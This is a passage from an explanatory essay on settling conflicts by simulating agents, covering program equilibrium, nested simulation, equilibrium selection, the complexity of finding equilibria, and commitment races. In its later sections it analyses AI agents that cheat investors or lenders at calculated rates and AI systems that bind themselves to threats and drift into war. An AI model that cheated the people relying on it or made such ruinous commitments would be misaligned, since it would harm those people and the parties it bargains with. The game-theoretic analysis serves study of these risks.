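Wars often involve allies or neutral powers. With three sides, a program might have to simulate both of the others, and each of those simulations would need two more. At ε = 0.01, each copy starts 1.98 simulations on average, so the tenth level has more than 900 on average.

The small chance of stopping is no longer enough to end the process. Let h be the probability that everything a copy starts eventually finishes. Either the copy stops at once, or both of its simulations have to finish, so

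h = ε + (1 − ε)h<sup>2</sup>.

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). The chance of finishing within a given number of levels starts at ε and rises with the number of levels, but Cooper and colleagues show that it never exceeds ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.01, the programs finish about 1% of the time.

Each program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random. This is enough in a three-sided prisoner's dilemma, where the others can punish a defector by punishing everyone, but not when a program has to punish one particular side. If A simulates B and B defects, A can't tell whether B broke the agreement or was punishing C for breaking it.

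Cooper and colleagues prevent an endless loop by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004. The count is 2, so each program simulates two earlier rounds. For the first round, it runs copies of all the programs with the first two numbers removed. Their list starts with 0.004, so these copies act without simulating anything. For the second round, it removes only the first number, so those copies simulate one earlier round before acting. The real programs then choose their actions based on both rounds. No chain of simulations can be longer than the count, and every program can tell which one defected first.

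If a program ran every one of these simulations, their number would still explode, because the copies repeat each other's work. But each round contains only one distinct simulation per side, so a program can store the results and look them up. At ε = 0.01, the average is 99 rounds, so three sides need about 300 distinct simulations. Cooper and colleagues use this method to recover a folk theorem for any number of sides. If ε is small enough, the programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every side better off than under punishment.

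They also prove that programs can't always do this without the shared list. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, and those who cooperated get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9, but one pirate's lawyer can't stop a thief. Stealing therefore gains a pirate 4 if unpunished and costs 1 if the other two hire lawyers. To deter theft, the other two must be very likely to notice it and respond together.

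Without a shared list, each program's simulations go to a different random depth, and a program can only detect what happens at depths shallower than its own. Let t be the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches at least three quarters of the time. Suppose it steals whenever its depth is t or more. To make this unprofitable, the second pirate's program has to reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But then the second pirate could steal at depth t + 1 or more, and to deter that, the first pirate's program would have to reach t + 2 as often, which is impossible because t was the greatest depth it reached that often. One of the two can therefore always gain by stealing.

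With a shared list, all the programs are at the same depth, so the two punishers either both detect the theft or both miss it. The proof that cooperation fails without a list covers essentially all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. It doesn't cover Tennenholtz's program, which compares text. The pirates' game is also a difficult case. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games where each side's move separately adds to or subtracts from everyone's payoffs, as in the prisoner's dilemma above.

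### Watching the same simulation

The sides could also watch one simulation of their whole encounter instead of simulating each other separately, which is closer to the original proposal for settling a conflict. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this arrangement. Its players are agents that choose whatever serves them best, rather than fixed programs, and every agent, including each simulated copy, cares only about what happens in the real world.

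A single simulation does not get agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a device shows the two agents a simulation in which both cooperate. The simulated agents had no simulation to watch, so agents who see one know they are real. Nobody will respond to what they do next, and each gains 1 by defecting. They defect whatever the simulation showed, so the simulated agents had no reason to cooperate.

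Kovarik and colleagues give the simulated agents at every level their own simulation device. To keep this from going on forever, the device fails to run a simulation with some small probability, such as 1%. The two agents at the deepest level therefore have to act without seeing a simulation. The agents one level up watch them and then act, the agents above those watch both levels, and so on up to the real agents, who see every level before they choose.

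An agent that has watched, say, 40 levels of simulation doesn't know whether it is real or is itself being simulated and watched. This assumes that agents can't tell a simulation from reality, which may be hard to arrange for capable agents. Under that assumption, the probability that the agent is real is 1%. Suppose both sides follow the rule "cooperate unless someone has defected at a level below". If the agent is real, it gains 1 by defecting. If it is simulated, the real agents will see the defection and attack each other, so its side gets 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore changes its expected payoff by 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so it cooperates.

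A player makes the same calculation in a repeated game that may end after any round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Only the last round counts, but a player who doesn't know which round that is has to treat every round as possibly the last. Kovarik and colleagues prove that nested simulation is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts for slightly less than the one before. Any set of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both, so they have the same equilibria.

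### A limited number of levels

Real computers can run only so many simulations. Suppose the device continues with probability 0.8 after each of the first three decisions but can never run a fourth level. The probability that the real agents see no simulations is 0.2. They see one level with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, two with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. These are the weights of the four rounds in the equivalent repeated game. (Kovarik and colleagues give the same weights, but the sequence of chances printed in their paper has one 0.8 too many.)

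In the prisoner's dilemma, this limit prevents cooperation. Agents who have watched three levels know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have watched two levels know that anyone watching them will defect regardless, so they defect too. The same reasoning then applies to agents who have watched one level, and then to those who have watched none. If the device always ran all three levels, the real agents would always know they were real, and the simulations would make no difference.

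Strictly, even a limit of 1,000 levels has this effect if both agents know about it. But with a 1% chance of refusal at each level, the device would reach the limit only about once in 23,000 runs. An agent who planned to defect only then would gain about 0.00004 on average, so agents who ignored gains this small could still cooperate. Limits also undermine cooperation less in games with several equilibria, because the players can punish defection by playing a bad equilibrium in the last round.

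### What the programs can demand

Any method with a folk theorem can stabilise bad bargains as well as good ones. With nested simulation, A could adopt a strategy that defects whenever the number of levels below is divisible by 10 and demands that B cooperate anyway. If B ever refuses, A defects at every later level. At a 1% chance of refusal, the number is divisible by 10 in about 10.5% of runs, so A gets about 2.10 on average and B gets 1.79. B does better by accepting this than by defecting, which would give it about 1. A could demand more, up to an average payoff of almost 2.5, which would leave B with barely more than 1.

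Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use the device only if each prefers the result to the original game, since each would have to hand its decision to an agent that the device can simulate. This would rule out results in which someone gets less than 1, but it wouldn't protect B from A's demand, because B would still get 1.79.

The dispute over a prize worth 100 also has many stable outcomes. Suppose either side can force a war, which leaves A with 50 and B with 30, and neither can do anything worse to the other. A pair of programs could settle on 60 for A and 40 for B, and neither side would gain by replacing its program. The same is true of a pair that gives A 69 and B 31, or A 51 and B 49, if each program chooses war whenever the other claims a larger share.

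## Is there only one outcome for the simulation to report?

When programs can read each other's code, many divisions of the same prize can be stable. A similar problem arises in conflicts where neither side can read the other's strategy. Fixed-point theorems guarantee that a self-consistent prediction exists in many cases, but not that it is unique or that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

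### Conflicts with a single value

A two-player game is zero-sum if one side always gains exactly what the other loses. By the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, every such game with finitely many strategies has a single value, v. One player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can keep that average from going above v.

In matching pennies, either player can break even on average by tossing a fair coin, so the value is 0. A simulator can report this value even though it can't predict the next toss. In the chase from London, the value is 40 points to Moriarty. If he goes to Dover with probability 0.6, he averages 40 whichever station Holmes chooses.

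A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all have the same value. For example, a general who can guard the north pass equally well from either bank of a river can divide his time between the banks in any proportion without changing the value. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) points out that a program for solving such games selects one of these equilibria, and that they can differ in how well they do against opponents who make mistakes. A simulator can therefore report the game's value with more confidence than the players' moves.

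The war over a prize worth 100 has the same structure. The two payoffs always add up to 80, so A can gain only what B loses. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change which strategies are best, so the minimax theorem still applies. If both sides play as well as possible, A's chance of winning is a definite number, such as the 0.6 assumed earlier.

This no longer holds if the sides can choose how destructive the war is, or whether to fight at all, because both can then lose. It also fails with three sides. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) recounts von Neumann and Morgenstern's observation that adding a player can make any game zero-sum. The extra player makes no decisions and gains whatever the others lose in total. A minimax theorem for three-player zero-sum games would therefore have to cover every two-sided conflict,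 including those with no single value.

### A standoff with three equilibria

Suppose two navies meet in a disputed strait, and each can escalate or yield. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B escalates | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A escalates** | −10, −10 | 6, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. If A expects B to yield, A does better by escalating, which brings 6 instead of 3. If A expects B to escalate, A does better by yielding, which brings 0 instead of −10. So there is one equilibrium in which A escalates and B yields, and another in which B escalates and A yields. Both yielding isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain by escalating.

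There is also a mixed equilibrium. If B escalates with probability p, A expects −10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 16p from escalating and 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p from yielding. These are equal when

6 − 16p = 3 − 3p, so p = 3/13, or about 0.23.

When both sides escalate with this probability, each expects a payoff of 30/13, or about 2.31. Both yield about 59% of the time, exactly one escalates about 36% of the time, and both escalate about 5.3% of the time.

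A faithful simulator of ideally rational players could report any of these three equilibria. Each would hold if the simulator published it and both sides believed it, but A's payoff would be 6, 0 or 2.31 depending on which one the simulator reported.

The sides might also fail to agree on a settlement before any simulation. If each side expects the equilibrium that gives it 6, they demand 12 in total when there are only 6 to share. This could happen even if both sides knew all the same facts and accepted the same theory, whereas Fearon traced such disagreements to private information. If each then acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both escalate, much as the two armies met on the bridge. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this danger for a similar game in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*.

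### Rules for choosing an equilibrium

The sides could give the simulator a rule for choosing among equilibria. One natural rule is to treat the sides alike whenever their positions are alike. In the standoff, only the mixed equilibrium satisfies this rule, and it has a 5.3% chance of disaster.

Another criterion, stability, gives the opposite answer. In games without certain exact ties, every equilibrium has an index of either +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that, for a broad class of processes by which players adjust their strategies, an equilibrium can attract nearby play only if its index is +1. In the standoff, the two lopsided equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has −1. If B's probability of escalating rises slightly above 3/13, A's best response is to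 yield every time, which gives B a reason to escalate every time. The mixed equilibrium, which is the fair one, is therefore unstable, and only the two lopsided equilibria are stable.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a more elaborate rule, the tracing procedure. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) describes it. The players start with prior beliefs about each other and at first respond only to those. They then give gradually more weight, t, to what the other players actually do, until at t = 1 the prior beliefs no longer count. In almost every game, following the equilibrium as t rises leads to exactly one equilibrium of the original game.

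Suppose the prior beliefs in the standoff are that A will escalate with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. Both probabilities exceed 3/13, so both sides begin by yielding. While B yields, A faces a 0.4(1 − t) chance of escalation, which falls below 3/13 at about t = 0.42, and A starts to escalate. B would have done the same at about t = 0.54, but A is already escalating by then, so B keeps yielding. The procedure gives A 6 and B nothing. If the prior beliefs were swapped, B would get the 6. If they were equal, the path would split, and only the branch to the mixed equilibrium would give both sides the same payoff.

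The rule picks an outcome, but a difference of ten percentage points in the prior beliefs can decide who gets everything. Two sides that couldn't agree on how to divide the strait would have little reason to agree on those beliefs.

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people choose among equilibria by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoffs. If two people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often pick 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where some answers stood out for cultural reasons. Asking the models to reason more didn't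 help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

A focal point helps only to the extent that the players agree about what stands out. Aharon and colleagues note that a unique focal point requires strong assumptions, such as that all the players judge salience and break ties in the same way. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, so systems from two rival developers might coordinate especially badly. Each side in a conflict would also like a different option to stand out, which isn't true of people naming numbers.

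A trusted verdict could be the focal point. If each navy expects the other to follow whatever the simulator publishes, then a verdict of "A escalates and B yields" would come true, and so would the reverse. A fair coin could choose between these two equilibria just as well, and would give each side 3 on average with no risk of war, which is better than the mixed equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues make a related point about a game in which players try to choose the same colour. A shared random signal lets them coordinate perfectly while still treating all the colours alike. A simulation used this way would settle the dispute by acting as a lottery rather than by predicting the outcome.

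### Running the actual agents

The simulator could instead run the two agents that would actually face each other and see what they do, which requires no theory of rational choice. If A's program always escalates and B's program yields to opponents that always escalate, the run ends with payoffs of 6 for A and 0 for B, even if the game has other equilibria.

In an experiment by Aharon and colleagues, two sizes of the same language model played the Bargaining Table game against recorded human choices. In this game, two players each say which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Any division they agree on is an equilibrium, so a game with ten discs has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, equilibria. With the standard instructions, both versions of the model averaged about 28.5 points, but the human side averaged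 32.0 against the larger version and 18.8 against the smaller one. The rules and equilibria were the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted this difference from them.

Running the agents gives a definite answer only if their strategies are fixed before the run. Suppose a trial run gives B the 6, and A's developers respond by submitting a program that always escalates. The trial result was correct for A's old program, but it doesn't predict what happens with the new one. If B's developers make the same change, the next run ends at −10 each. While either side can still revise its program, the simulator has no final pair of strategies to run, and the developers face the same problem of several equilibria when they choose which programs to submit.

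Even fixed strategies can leave the outcome undetermined if they depend on the simulation's verdict. Suppose each navy has orders to escalate if the verdict is that the other will yield, and to yield otherwise. The verdict "A escalates, B yields" would make A escalate and B yield, so it would be correct. The opposite verdict would be correct for the same reason. To get one answer, the sides must specify what the simulated navies will read as well as how they will respond. If the simulated navies read nothing, the simulation has a definite outcome, or definite odds if they randomise.

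Letting the agents practise against each other until their strategies stop changing might not work either. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that no known learning process is both easy to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. They conjecture that none exists unless every PPAD problem can be solved quickly. The players could always reach an equilibrium by picking one and moving straight towards it, but they would have to know it already. If the agents keep changing, the simulated outcome depends on when the simulator stops their training, so the sides would have to agree on that too.

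### Reporting a probability for each outcome

If the simulator can't determine which equilibrium the sides will reach, it could report how likely each one is. Wolpert (2018) defends this approach in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, arguing that a scientist should treat players like any other physical system and turn partial information into a probability distribution over everything they might do.

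Suppose the simulator assigns probability w to the equilibrium that favours A and 1 − w to the one that favours B. A's expected payoff is then 6w. The payoffs in the standoff are consistent with any w from 0 to 1, so w has to be based on something else, such as evidence about how these agents have behaved before. Without such evidence, arguing about w is just another way of arguing about the split, which is the kind of regress Clifton worried about.

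Wolpert shows that the best single prediction to draw from the distribution depends on how the forecaster will use the prediction and which errors matter most. If w is 0.55, the average outcome gives A 3.3, but the most likely outcome gives A all 6.

The distribution may also become wrong once the sides read it. If w is 1/2, the forecast is that each side escalates half the time. A side that knew nothing else would expect −2 from escalating and 1.5 from yielding, so both would yield. Wolpert points out that even if a forecaster is certain that the players will be in some equilibrium, an average over several equilibria usually describes players who are not best responding to each other.

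Allowing for mistakes can leave only one self-consistent forecast. In a model called quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. In one version, each extra point of expected payoff multiplies the odds of choosing an action by a fixed factor. If that factor is about 1.1, the standoff has one self-consistent forecast, in which each side escalates about 43% of the time and both do so about 19% of the time. A higher factor means the agents choose what is best for them more reliably, but above about 1.4 there are three self-consistent forecasts again, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one will come true.

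### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

The standoff takes a few lines of algebra to solve, but a war could involve far more strategies. A side that makes 20 yes-or-no decisions has about a million combinations of choices. For two-player zero-sum games, a standard method called linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the payoff table's size. For other games, nobody knows a method with this guarantee.

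*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, proves that finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with at least three players. Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

A PPAD problem is like finding the end of a path in an enormous network. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, and the searcher starts at a point with an arrow out but none in. Following the arrows eventually leads to a dead end, because the number of points is finite and the path can never revisit one. A short program can compute any point's neighbours, but the searcher has no map of the whole network. If each point has a 100-bit label, the path could have around 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

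Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete because any path problem in PPAD can be rewritten as a game whose equilibria give an end of a path, and any game can be rewritten as a path problem. A fast method for solving one would therefore give a fast method for solving the other. The better-known class, NP-complete, doesn't fit because much of the difficulty of its problems comes from the possibility that no solution exists, and every finite game has an equilibrium.

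Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. They would be easy if P = NP, and might be easy even if P ≠ NP. The main evidence that they are hard is that researchers have looked for fast algorithms for decades without finding one. The same was true of 3-SAT before the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted.

The result is also a worst-case claim. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the article by Daskalakis and colleagues, notes the objection that a game built to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to arise naturally. Researchers have found fast methods for several restricted classes of games, and for games with randomly chosen payoffs they can find an equilibrium quickly with high probability. But Chen and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to the payoffs of a hard game probably doesn't make it easy.

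An approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing strategy, may be enough for a settlement because the losses from war leave a margin for error. Chen and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the permitted gain has to shrink as the game grows. If the permitted gain is fixed, a known method finds one in more than polynomial but far less than exponential time.

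Finding a particular equilibrium can be harder than finding any equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium chosen by the tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The result may also be hard to check. B could quickly confirm that a verdict is an equilibrium, but there is no obvious short proof that the procedure selects it.

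It can even be hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, showed how to turn any logical formula of a standard kind into a two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players get 0. It has another, in which both get 1, only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. Determining whether a second equilibrium exists is therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A simulator that stopped at the first equilibrium it found could miss one that both players would prefer.

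These results concern simulators that try to work out what ideally rational players would do. Real agents face the same difficulty. In the commentary, hypothetical users of game theory ask, "If my computer cannot compute it, how can players in the market do it?" Agents that can't find an equilibrium will still do something, and a simulator can report what they do by running their fixed programs, without finding an equilibrium itself.

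## Would a side change its strategy because it will be simulated?

Simulating two fixed programs produces a definite result, but people have to write those programs first. If they know that a simulation will settle the dispute, they may write different programs from the ones they would have sent to a real war. A side may also refuse to take part, or use the simulation to learn the other side's secrets.

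### A hidden weapon

Suppose Alice and Bob are close to war. If they fight, the loser would hand over something worth 20, and the fighting itself would do 2 worth of damage to the winner and 10 to the loser. The winner would end up with 18 and the loser with −30. Alice is stronger and normally wins. But half the time Bob has a secret weapon, such as a way to crash her computer systems, that gives him an even chance of winning. Alice doesn't know whether he has it. She can find and fix her weaknesses, which would reduce her payoff by 3 but make her certain to win.

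Bob proposes arbitration, in which a trusted third party inspects both sides, simulates the war and orders the transfer that the war would have produced on average. If Bob has no weapon, he pays Alice 20. If he has one, each side would win half the time, so nobody pays.

If Alice accepts, she gets 0 or 20, which is 10 on average. If she refuses, prepares and fights, she gets 18 − 3 = 15 whether or not Bob has the weapon. She therefore refuses, so it isn't an equilibrium for Bob always to propose arbitration and Alice always to accept.

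One reply is that both sides should sign a binding treaty before the third party looks at anything. Alice would then learn about the weapon, but she would also bear the loss it would have caused her in the war. This stops her from reading the verdict before she commits. If she could, she would take the 20 when Bob had no weapon and prepare for war when he had one, which would bring her 17.5 on average, and Bob would have revealed his weapon for nothing. But the treaty doesn't give Alice a reason to sign, because she still expects 10 if she signs and 15 if she doesn't.

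The problem is that the terms give each side what it could expect if Alice fought unprepared, which she wouldn't do if she had time to prepare. If Bob instead pays 5 when the third party finds a weapon and 27 when it doesn't, Alice averages 16, which is better than 15. Bob also prefers this to war, because with the weapon even a surprise attack on an unprepared Alice would cost him 6 on average, and without it war would cost him 30. Both sides still have to sign first, because Alice would back out if she saw the weapon while she could still prepare.

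Even under these terms, Bob benefits from getting a weapon before the arbitration. Having one saves him 22, whereas it would save him nothing in a war against a prepared Alice.

### Paying to check an opponent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* analyses this kind of incentive in games where one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, a company offers an investor an AI to manage $100,000. If the investor accepts and the AI is honest, the investor and the company each gain $25,000. If the AI cheats, the company takes $150,000 and the investor loses the $100,000. If the investor declines, neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation, the company is too likely to cheat, so the investor declines.

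The company then shares some of the AI's code, and for $7,000 the investor can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and see whether it will cheat. The AI can't tell whether anyone has simulated it, or at least can't react to it.

In the equilibrium where they do business, both sides randomise, so the company still cheats sometimes. If it were always honest, the investor would save the $7,000 by trusting it without checking, and the company would then gain by cheating.

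Let d be the probability that the AI cheats. In thousands of dollars, trusting it without simulating it brings the investor 25(1 − d) − 100d. Simulating it brings 25(1 − d) − 7, because the investor walks away from an AI that would cheat. The two payoffs are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI cheats 7% of the time.

Let s be the probability that the investor simulates the AI instead of trusting it blindly. Honesty brings the company 25 either way. Cheating brings 150 if the investor doesn't simulate and nothing otherwise, an average of 150(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal when 1 − s = 25/150, so the investor simulates five times in six.

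On average the investor gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. A cheaper simulation would make the company cheat less often but wouldn't change how often the investor checks. At a cost of $1,000, the AI would cheat 1% of the time, and the investor would still simulate it five times in six. The bad outcome also remains possible, because if the company is very likely to cheat, the investor does best by walking away without paying for a simulation.

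The paper proves more generally that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that one side can't trust the other, and simulating the other takes few enough resources, there is an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any without simulation.

### Who gains from a simulation

Conflicts usually involve more than a lack of trust. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain from simulation. If the game is worth v to the simulator, it gets at least v in every equilibrium, even after subtracting the resources used for any simulation, because it can always ignore the tool and play as it would have without it. The other side therefore gets at most −v. The war over a prize worth 100 has the same structure once the sides are committed to fighting, so neither side would want the enemy to be able to simulate its plans.

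Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose two partners could each earn 100 from a business, and one of them will choose the password that protects the money. If the other can easily simulate that choice, he will learn the password and steal the money. The partner choosing the password expects this and refuses to start the business. Two countries that open their military software to each other's simulators run a similar risk.

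In another example, called the commitment game, the simulated side gains at the simulator's expense. The simulator chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whichever row the other chooses. The row player expects this and chooses Down, so the payoffs are 2 and 1.

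Now suppose the row player can simulate the column player for free, and the column player expects this. The row player will see the column player's choice and respond to Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, or to Right with Up, which gives the column player 2. The column player therefore chooses Right, which lowers the row player's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the column player's from 1 to 2.

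The row player has lost 1 because of a tool that is free and optional. Declining to use the tool doesn't help once the column player has settled on Right, because Up is still the best response. To avoid the loss, the row player would have to convince the column player beforehand that it wouldn't simulate.

The original outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that the column player will choose Right by mistake, simulating is better than always choosing Down, and a column player who expects to be simulated prefers Right. Slightly reducing the row player's payoff for simulating makes little difference. If the reduction is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the column player chooses Right 95% of the time. Their average payoffs are 0.95 and 2.

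The same thing can happen in the standoff between two navies, which has one equilibrium that favours A and one that favours B. If A is certain to simulate B and respond as well as it can, B orders its navy to escalate. A sees the order and yields, so B gets 6, A gets nothing, and the equilibrium that favoured A disappears.

### Reading only the odds

These results assume that the simulator can predict the opponent's random choices. An opponent can prevent this by keeping its random seed secret, so the simulator may learn only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) found that this unpredictability removes the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game.

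In one example, a man asks a woman to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. If she lends the money and the robot is honest, the man and the woman each gain $20,000. If the robot cheats, he gains $100,000 and she loses it. She can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's probability of cheating.

Suppose he is about to send a robot that never cheats. He could replace it with one that cheats 1% of the time, and she would still trust it. If the robot is honest with probability q, lending brings her, in thousands of dollars,

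20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100.

At q = 0.85, 120q − 100 is 2, just enough to cover the $2,000 cost of the simulation. But he can lower q further, because she has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to lend. She will lend as long as 120q − 100 isn't negative, so q can fall to 100/120, and the robot can cheat one time in six, or about 17% of the time.

She can foresee this, so she doesn't pay for a simulation, which would cost her $2,000 and at best lead to a loan that brings her nothing on average. Without a simulation, he gains most by sending a robot that always cheats, so she doesn't lend. The benefit disappears even if the simulation costs only a dollar.

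Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, this kind of simulation can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both players than the original ones. They assume that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both players.

The benefit can return if the lender has a middle option. Suppose she can also offer a safer loan, which brings each side 10 if the robot is honest and transfers only 25 from her to him if it cheats. The safer loan is worth 35q − 25 to her, so she prefers the full loan only if q is above 75/85, or about 88%. He wants the full loan, so he has a reason not to lower q below that level, where the full loan is worth about 5.9 to her.

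There is then an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes makes the safer loan without checking. He usually sends the 88% honest robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always cheats. Both make a profit on average.

A side in a conflict can take advantage of being predictable in much the same way. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A would get 50 from war. If B knows that A will simulate it and accept anything better than war, B can commit to demanding 49. A then gets 51, and B gets almost all of what the two sides save by not fighting.

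### Commitment races

If A can do the same to B, each side wants to bind itself before the other does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this contest among agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the threats to work, and they give in to credible threats however those threats came about. If two of them drive towards each other in a game of chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

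An agent that learns of its opponent's commitment before making its own is in effect second, regardless of which acts earlier in time. An agent that simulates its opponent before choosing a strategy therefore risks losing the chance to commit first.

The race is dangerous because both sides may commit before either knows what the other has done. Kokotajlo's example is two AI systems that commit to punishing anyone who bullies them but disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

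These rules often agree, but not always. Suppose that in the dispute over a prize worth 100, A can't make use of more than 60. Compared with war, A can gain at most 10 and B at most 20. The Nash solution gives each side a gain of 10, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its largest possible gain, so A gets about 56.7 and B about 43.3. If A has bound itself to the first rule and B to the second, their demands add up to about 103.3, which is more than the prize, so they go to war even though each thinks its demand is fair.

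Both sides would do better if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo therefore expects such agents to commit earlier than they should, perhaps before they understand enough to avoid a mistake like this one.

One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Part of the reason is reputation, since a child who hands over lunch money to one bully may attract others. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code, and might find it easier than a person would to convince others that it had done so. It might also care less about its reputation if it didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Kokotajlo presents all this as a possible problem and isn't certain that it is a big one.

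Clifton points out that transparency could make the race to commit first better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before the rival finishes building it. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. A simulator that reads both sides' code would make commitments easier to detect and therefore more worthwhile to make.

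### When the better predictor loses

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which the better predictor does worse. A human and a program that can simulate the human perfectly each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The human doesn't know how the program works but has heard that it is a very good predictor. If the human writes 9, the program will predict this and do best by writing 1. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and the program gets $1.

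The program doesn't have to predict perfectly for this to work. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a smaller version in which the players in effect choose between 1 and 2, and get nothing if the total is more than 3. If the program predicts correctly with probability p, the human gets 2p on average by choosing 2, and 1 for certain by choosing 1. Choosing 2 is therefore better whenever the program is right more than half the time.

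The related "agent simulates predictor" problem comes from Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects an agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always contains $1,000, and the agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes.

Suppose the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. It can work out whether the closed box is full, and either way it would gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes. But the predictor may be able to foresee that the agent will take both by general reasoning, without repeating all of the agent's calculations. If so, the predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

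*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions in which both the agent and the predictor search for proofs. In one, the agent can't search as far as the predictor, but its axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. The agent can therefore prove that the closed box is full exactly when it takes only that box, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. In the other, the agent can search further than the predictor but has weaker axioms, and it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Extra computing power hurts an agent that uses it to look up the prediction and then treats the result as already settled, but it isn't harmful in itself.

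### Choosing a response in advance

An agent can also use its predictability to resist threats. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher can read an AI agent's code and predict its actions. The researcher has a virus that, if released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent seems very likely to pay.

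An agent that decides only after the virus is released will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent is certain to refuse, the researcher has no reason to release it, and the agent loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore recommend that agents choose a policy, a rule for how to respond to anything they might observe, and follow it whatever they then see. Such agents are called updateless because they choose their policy before updating their beliefs on what they observe.

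A policy of refusing threats works against a researcher who checks before making one, but it is less useful against an opponent who has already committed without checking. In the number game, the program could adopt a policy of never writing 1 in response to a 9. But a human who had heard only that the program predicts well might write 9 anyway, and both would get nothing.

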